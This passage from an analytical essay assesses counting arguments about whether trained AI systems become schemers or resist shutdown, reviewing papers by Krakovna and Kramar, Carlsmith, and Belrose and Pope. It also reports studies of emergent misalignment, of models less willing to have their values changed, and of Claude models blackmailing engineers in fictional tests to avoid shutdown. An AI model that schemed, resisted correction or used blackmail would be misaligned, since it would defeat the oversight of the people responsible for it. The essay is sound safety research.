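Part of this result comes from how the model treats shutdown. The robot's Off state gave reward at every step forever, but here shutdown gives reward only once. With a discount rate of 0.99, an agent that can stay in one other state collects the equivalent of 100 times that state's reward. If both rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, shutting down is better with probability 1/200, although the theorem guarantees survival for only half of the goals. Negative rewards would have the opposite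 effect. If every state had a reward of −1, the total would be −1 for shutting down and −100 for carrying on.

To turn this count into a forecast, Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks the learned goal uniformly at random from the training-compatible set. No such distribution exists, because doubling all the rewards of a compatible goal gives another compatible goal, so the set is unbounded. But it is enough to make the weaker assumption that goals are equally likely if they differ only by one of the n swaps. This is a form of exchangeability that applies only to states the agent hasn't visited. If a goal that favours shutdown can be up to ρ times as likely as its swapped versions, the guarantee falls to n/(n + ρ), as before.

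*The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper about how AI systems might treat human override as a drawback, describes the result as moving the idealization from optimality to training-compatibility without removing it. Krakovna and Kramar themselves list the random draw among the assumptions they would like others to relax or investigate.

Permuting only the unvisited states is more reasonable than permuting everything, because it preserves what the agent has learned. But it assumes that this learning has no bearing on how the agent will value new states. One of the paper's own examples, from the video game CoinRun, suggests otherwise. Researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end anyway. It had learned the wrong goal, but one that still made sense in the new levels. If training had drawn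 the rewards of the new states at random, the agent would have had no particular reason to head for either the coin or the end.

### A count that fails on addition

Another counting argument concerns "schemers", which are models that perform well in training as part of a strategy to gain power later. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, estimates about a 25% chance that training a somewhat better-than-human model with roughly current methods would produce a schemer, if the model pursues coherent goals and understands its own situation. Carlsmith discusses the argument that a non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to get high reward, whereas a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, since it will behave well in training for strategic reasons. More schemers than non-schemers therefore get high reward, so other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

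Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning leads to a false prediction about ordinary machine learning. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained a network to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions from pairs to sums is 19,999 to the power of 100 million, or about 1.10 × 10^430,100,828. The training set contained only 992 problems. About 2.75 × 10^430,096,561 functions get all 992 right, but almost all of these are useless on any other problem. A function picked at random from them would get a new problem right about once in 19,999 tries, whereas the trained network does solve new problems.

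Suppose we permute the correct addition function's answers among the problems outside the training set. A typical permuted function gets only about one in 15,000 of those problems right. All these functions fit the training data perfectly, just as all of Krakovna and Kramar's permuted goals do. If training selected among the functions as evenly as they assume it selects among goals, networks would almost never learn to add.

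Networks can represent the bad functions even when ordinary training doesn't produce them. Other researchers trained image classifiers to do well on the training images but badly on new ones. These "poisoned" networks had near-perfect accuracy in training and did no better than chance on images they hadn't seen, whereas ordinary training found a network that was 98.5% accurate on unseen images.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, citing the paradoxes covered earlier. They also consider Huemer's proposal to apply indifference only to whatever explains the rest. This could justify counting goals if an AI held its goal in something like a slot, separate from the machinery that pursues it, so that the goal explained the behaviour. They doubt that training produces such a slot, because training a whole network for its task is usually more efficient than keeping a general-purpose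 planner that could serve any goal. They think an AI's goals are better understood as a summary of its behaviour, which depends on the training data.

Their view of goals is more controversial than the addition example, which doesn't depend on it. Even if a network contains an explicit goal, training influenced what that goal is, and we would need a reason to think training made all the compatible goals equally likely.

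Turner agreed in 2024 that such counts are almost no evidence of what training will produce, and described the 2021 and 2022 papers on power-seeking as irrelevant counting arguments. Because many different settings of a network's parameters can produce the same behaviour, a better argument about scheming would have to compare how much of parameter space leads to scheming with how much leads to everything else. Turner thought this was much harder than counting functions, and that nobody understood networks well enough to do it. However, Turner was discussing models that developers pretrain on large amounts of text and then adjust lightly, and explicitly set aside systems trained to act autonomously. Developers now train many models to work as agents, so the argument leaves out a large share of current systems.

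### Counting parameter settings instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who has made counting arguments about deceptive models, agreed that counting functions doesn't work but said that those arguments had always counted parameter settings. Hubinger's example is a set of data points that lie on a straight line. Only one straight-line function fits them, while many functions memorize the points and do something arbitrary in between. But there are a huge number of ways to implement the line, because a simple rule leaves most of a program or network free to vary.

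Suppose a network has 100 parameters, each of which is 0 or 1. Implementing the line fixes 20 of them and leaves 80 free, so 2^80 settings produce it. Suppose also that 1,000 functions memorize the data, and that each fixes 60 parameters and leaves 40 free, so about 2^50 settings produce one of them. Counting functions favours memorizing by 1,000 to 1, while counting settings favours the line by about a billion to 1. If training picks evenly among the settings that fit the data, we should expect networks to generalize, as they do.

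The addition example doesn't refute this version of the count, but this version assumes a different prior over goals. Weighting parameter settings equally gives functions very unequal weights. A function and its permutations get the same weight only if equally many settings produce each of them. In the discussion under Belrose and Pope's essay, a commenter asked what counting still contributes once everything is weighted by simplicity. Another participant answered that one counts and multiplies by the relative probabilities, and that under any sensible weights most goals still differ from what people want. That may be right, but the conclusion then depends on the weights, which nobody in the discussion calculated.

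It is also hard to stick to counting parameter settings in an informal argument. A critic noted Hubinger's claim in a talk that there was essentially only one model of a certain well-aligned kind. That can't be true of parameter settings, because many of them produce the same model. Hubinger replied that the talk had presented the argument at a very high level.

Researchers have begun to measure volumes in parameter space. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimate how far they can change a trained network's parameters in each direction before its behaviour changes noticeably. From this they calculate the probability that parameters drawn at random from the network's initialization distribution would land in the same region. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the probability is about 1 in 10^360,000,000.

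They also compared an ordinary image classifier with a poisoned one, which occupied a smaller volume by the end of training. This fits what they call the volume hypothesis, that networks generalize well mainly because simple functions take up more of parameter space and training draws from that space fairly evenly. But they think the strongest version, in which training draws functions exactly in proportion to their volume, is probably false for real networks, and they don't know how close their estimates are to the true volumes.

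This is the right kind of quantity to replace an orbit count, but the method measures the region around only one network at a time. To forecast whether a trained agent will avoid shutdown, we would need the total volume of the networks that perform well in training and avoid shutdown, and the total volume of those that perform well and accept it. Scherlis and Belrose hope their estimates will eventually help detect scheming, but so far they have compared good and bad image classifiers, not networks with different goals.

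### When equal counting could still be right

Counting goals equally would make sense under one picture of a trained AI. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay described a program that reads "the goal is" and then takes whatever random bits come next as its goal. This program is shorter than one that names a particular goal, such as helpfulness, and it can end up with any goal. If the AI is a good enough strategist, almost any goal will lead it to behave well in training, because good behaviour keeps it from being corrected. Training would then not favour any of these goals over another.

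The addition example doesn't refute this picture. A function that gets new sums wrong has to treat them differently from the training problems, but a schemer can pursue the same goal during training and afterwards. However, the picture assumes that the model has a separate place for its goal, that the contents of that place are random, and that the model is already strategic before training has shaped what it wants. If its preferences form before it becomes strategic, training can influence them while they still affect its score. The same commenter doubted that the picture describes current language models well, and accepted that deception takes extra computation, which counts somewhat against deception.

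Carlsmith relies most on a looser argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to be a schemer and still get high reward, so without a further reason to think training would avoid schemers, the possibility deserves substantial weight. Belrose and Pope reply that the same argument could have been made about overfitting, the failure to generalize that their addition example illustrates, and would have been wrong.

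In reply, Carlsmith imagines that Bob went to a restaurant in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about Bob's tastes, we should think it quite likely that he ate Chinese food. Suppose we then learn that Bob went golfing last week, even though the city has 1,000 cinemas and only 100 golf courses. Counting would have wrongly led us to expect that he went to the cinema, but learning this hardly changes how likely we should think it is that he ate Chinese food. Carlsmith accepts that the same reasoning would have given overfitting a high probability before anyone had looked, and doesn't consider that unreasonable.

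The analogy shows that one failed forecast doesn't discredit all reasoning from numbers, but it describes machine learning less well, because there the evidence is more closely related to the question. How a network behaves in new situations is a question about generalization whether the task is addition or accepting shutdown, so its success with addition is more informative than Bob's golf. Carlsmith recognizes this possibility and asks which feature of generalizing networks would make scheming unlikely. Belrose and Pope briefly suggest that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, while a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply when it notices a subtle sign that it can get away with misbehaving.

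Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. Their criticism of equal counting doesn't support a number that low. Rejecting an argument for scheming leaves us with whatever probability we would have assigned without it, and indifference is no better a reason to think schemers are rare than to think they are likely. Their figure depends on the much shorter part of the essay about what networks tend to learn.

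The 2026 forum post *counting arguments in ai safety* argues that a count of possible goals depends on how we describe the possible minds. A commenter replied that friendly goals would make up a tiny share under almost any description. The post's author answered that this reply was itself a counting argument, since it gives every description equal weight.

The author then compared this with biology. Of all the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a tiny share would give it legs. Yet intelligent animals often have legs, because evolution selects for legs. The author thinks we don't know how hard it is to build a training process that selects for harmless goals as reliably, so the size of the space can't justify confidence in either direction. I find this more convincing than either the 25% or the 0.1%, but we still need evidence about the goals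 that training produces.

### What the goals of trained models look like

If training assigned values by shuffling a fixed list separately for each model, two models' values would be uncorrelated on average. The evidence could depart from this in two ways. Different models might have similar values (concentration), or a model's errors might follow a pattern traceable to its training (structured error).

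There is good evidence that language models' stated preferences are concentrated. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, asked which they preferred, and fitted a utility function to each model's answers. The more capable the models were, the more similar their utilities became, even across model families. Mazeika and colleagues suggest this is because the models are trained on overlapping data. That overlap also means the 23 models are not independent draws, and training on different text might have produced different shared values.

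Whether this concentration favours power-seeking depends on the kind of power. Mazeika and colleagues scored each outcome by how much power it would give an AI and compared the scores with the models' utilities. Most models moderately favoured power that involved no coercion, and this didn't change with scale. More capable models increasingly disfavoured coercive power, though some still favoured it. Larger models were also less willing to have their values changed, which is closer to the traditional worry about instrumental convergence. The paper notes that this doesn't show models actively resist such changes. Answers about hypothetical outcomes are also only indirect evidence of what a model will do when it has the chance.

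Other research shows structured error. Betley and colleagues (2025) took models that behaved well and trained them further on code with security flaws. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models began to behave badly in response to general prompts unrelated to code. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and one of the Qwen models. It didn't appear when the researchers used secure code or presented the insecure code as educational, so the models seem to have learned something about the code's purpose as well as its content.

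Later work found the same effect in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, with training data such as bad medical or risky financial advice. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that training a single very small add-on to the network can produce it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the damage was broad but uneven. They could partly predict which questions a model would answer badly from its internal activity before the harmful training.

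Shuffling a model's values would affect unrelated questions in unrelated ways, but here one narrow change pushed many answers in the same bad direction. Some answers to open-ended questions about power were disturbing, which offers some support for worrying about power-seeking. But the experiments trained models on harmful examples, so they don't show how often ordinary training goes wrong. They also suggest that a trained model's errors about different bad outcomes are far from independent, unlike those of the designer who valued each outcome separately.

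*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about new situations. It investigates why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. At the time, nearly all the models' safety training consisted of ordinary chat, while the tests had them use tools and act on their own. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that this difference was the main cause. In situations that safety training didn't cover, the models fell back on what they had learned from their original training text, which probably includes many science fiction stories about badly behaved AIs. In one test, misbehaviour was considerably more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

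This error is structured, and in these scenarios it favoured power-seeking. The scenarios resemble Krakovna and Kramar's setting, in which an agent has to decide about shutdown in circumstances its training didn't cover. But the models acted out a familiar kind of story, rather than behaving as if they had drawn values for the new circumstances at random.

If that explanation is right, changing the stories should change the behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and on fictional stories in which AIs behave well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. The test offered the same options before and after training, so a count of permuted goals would have given the same result both times. The count leaves out how likely the model is to act on each goal, which the training had changed.

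How well such a change carries over depends on what developers teach. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations much like those in the tests reduced its average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on a much smaller set of conversations in which Claude advised users about their own ethical dilemmas worked even better and gave the best results on a broader audit.

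Other recent work is less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey, who studies the inner workings of models at Anthropic, writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This means that training settles less of a model's behaviour than developers would like, but we can't tell from this what the model will do in the remaining cases, or whether it will seek power in them. On its own, the finding is therefore evidence of neither concentration nor structured error.

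Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, report better results for problems researchers already know how to measure. They had AI agents develop training methods against ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is compatible with Lindsey's findings, since a failure with a public benchmark is much easier to train against than one nobody has thought to test for.

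Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, considers most current language models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about later systems. Current models are evidence against the idea that training is equally likely to produce any goal that fits its data. They are weaker evidence about a system that can recognize when it is being trained and plan around it, because we could infer less about that system's goal from its good behaviour during training.
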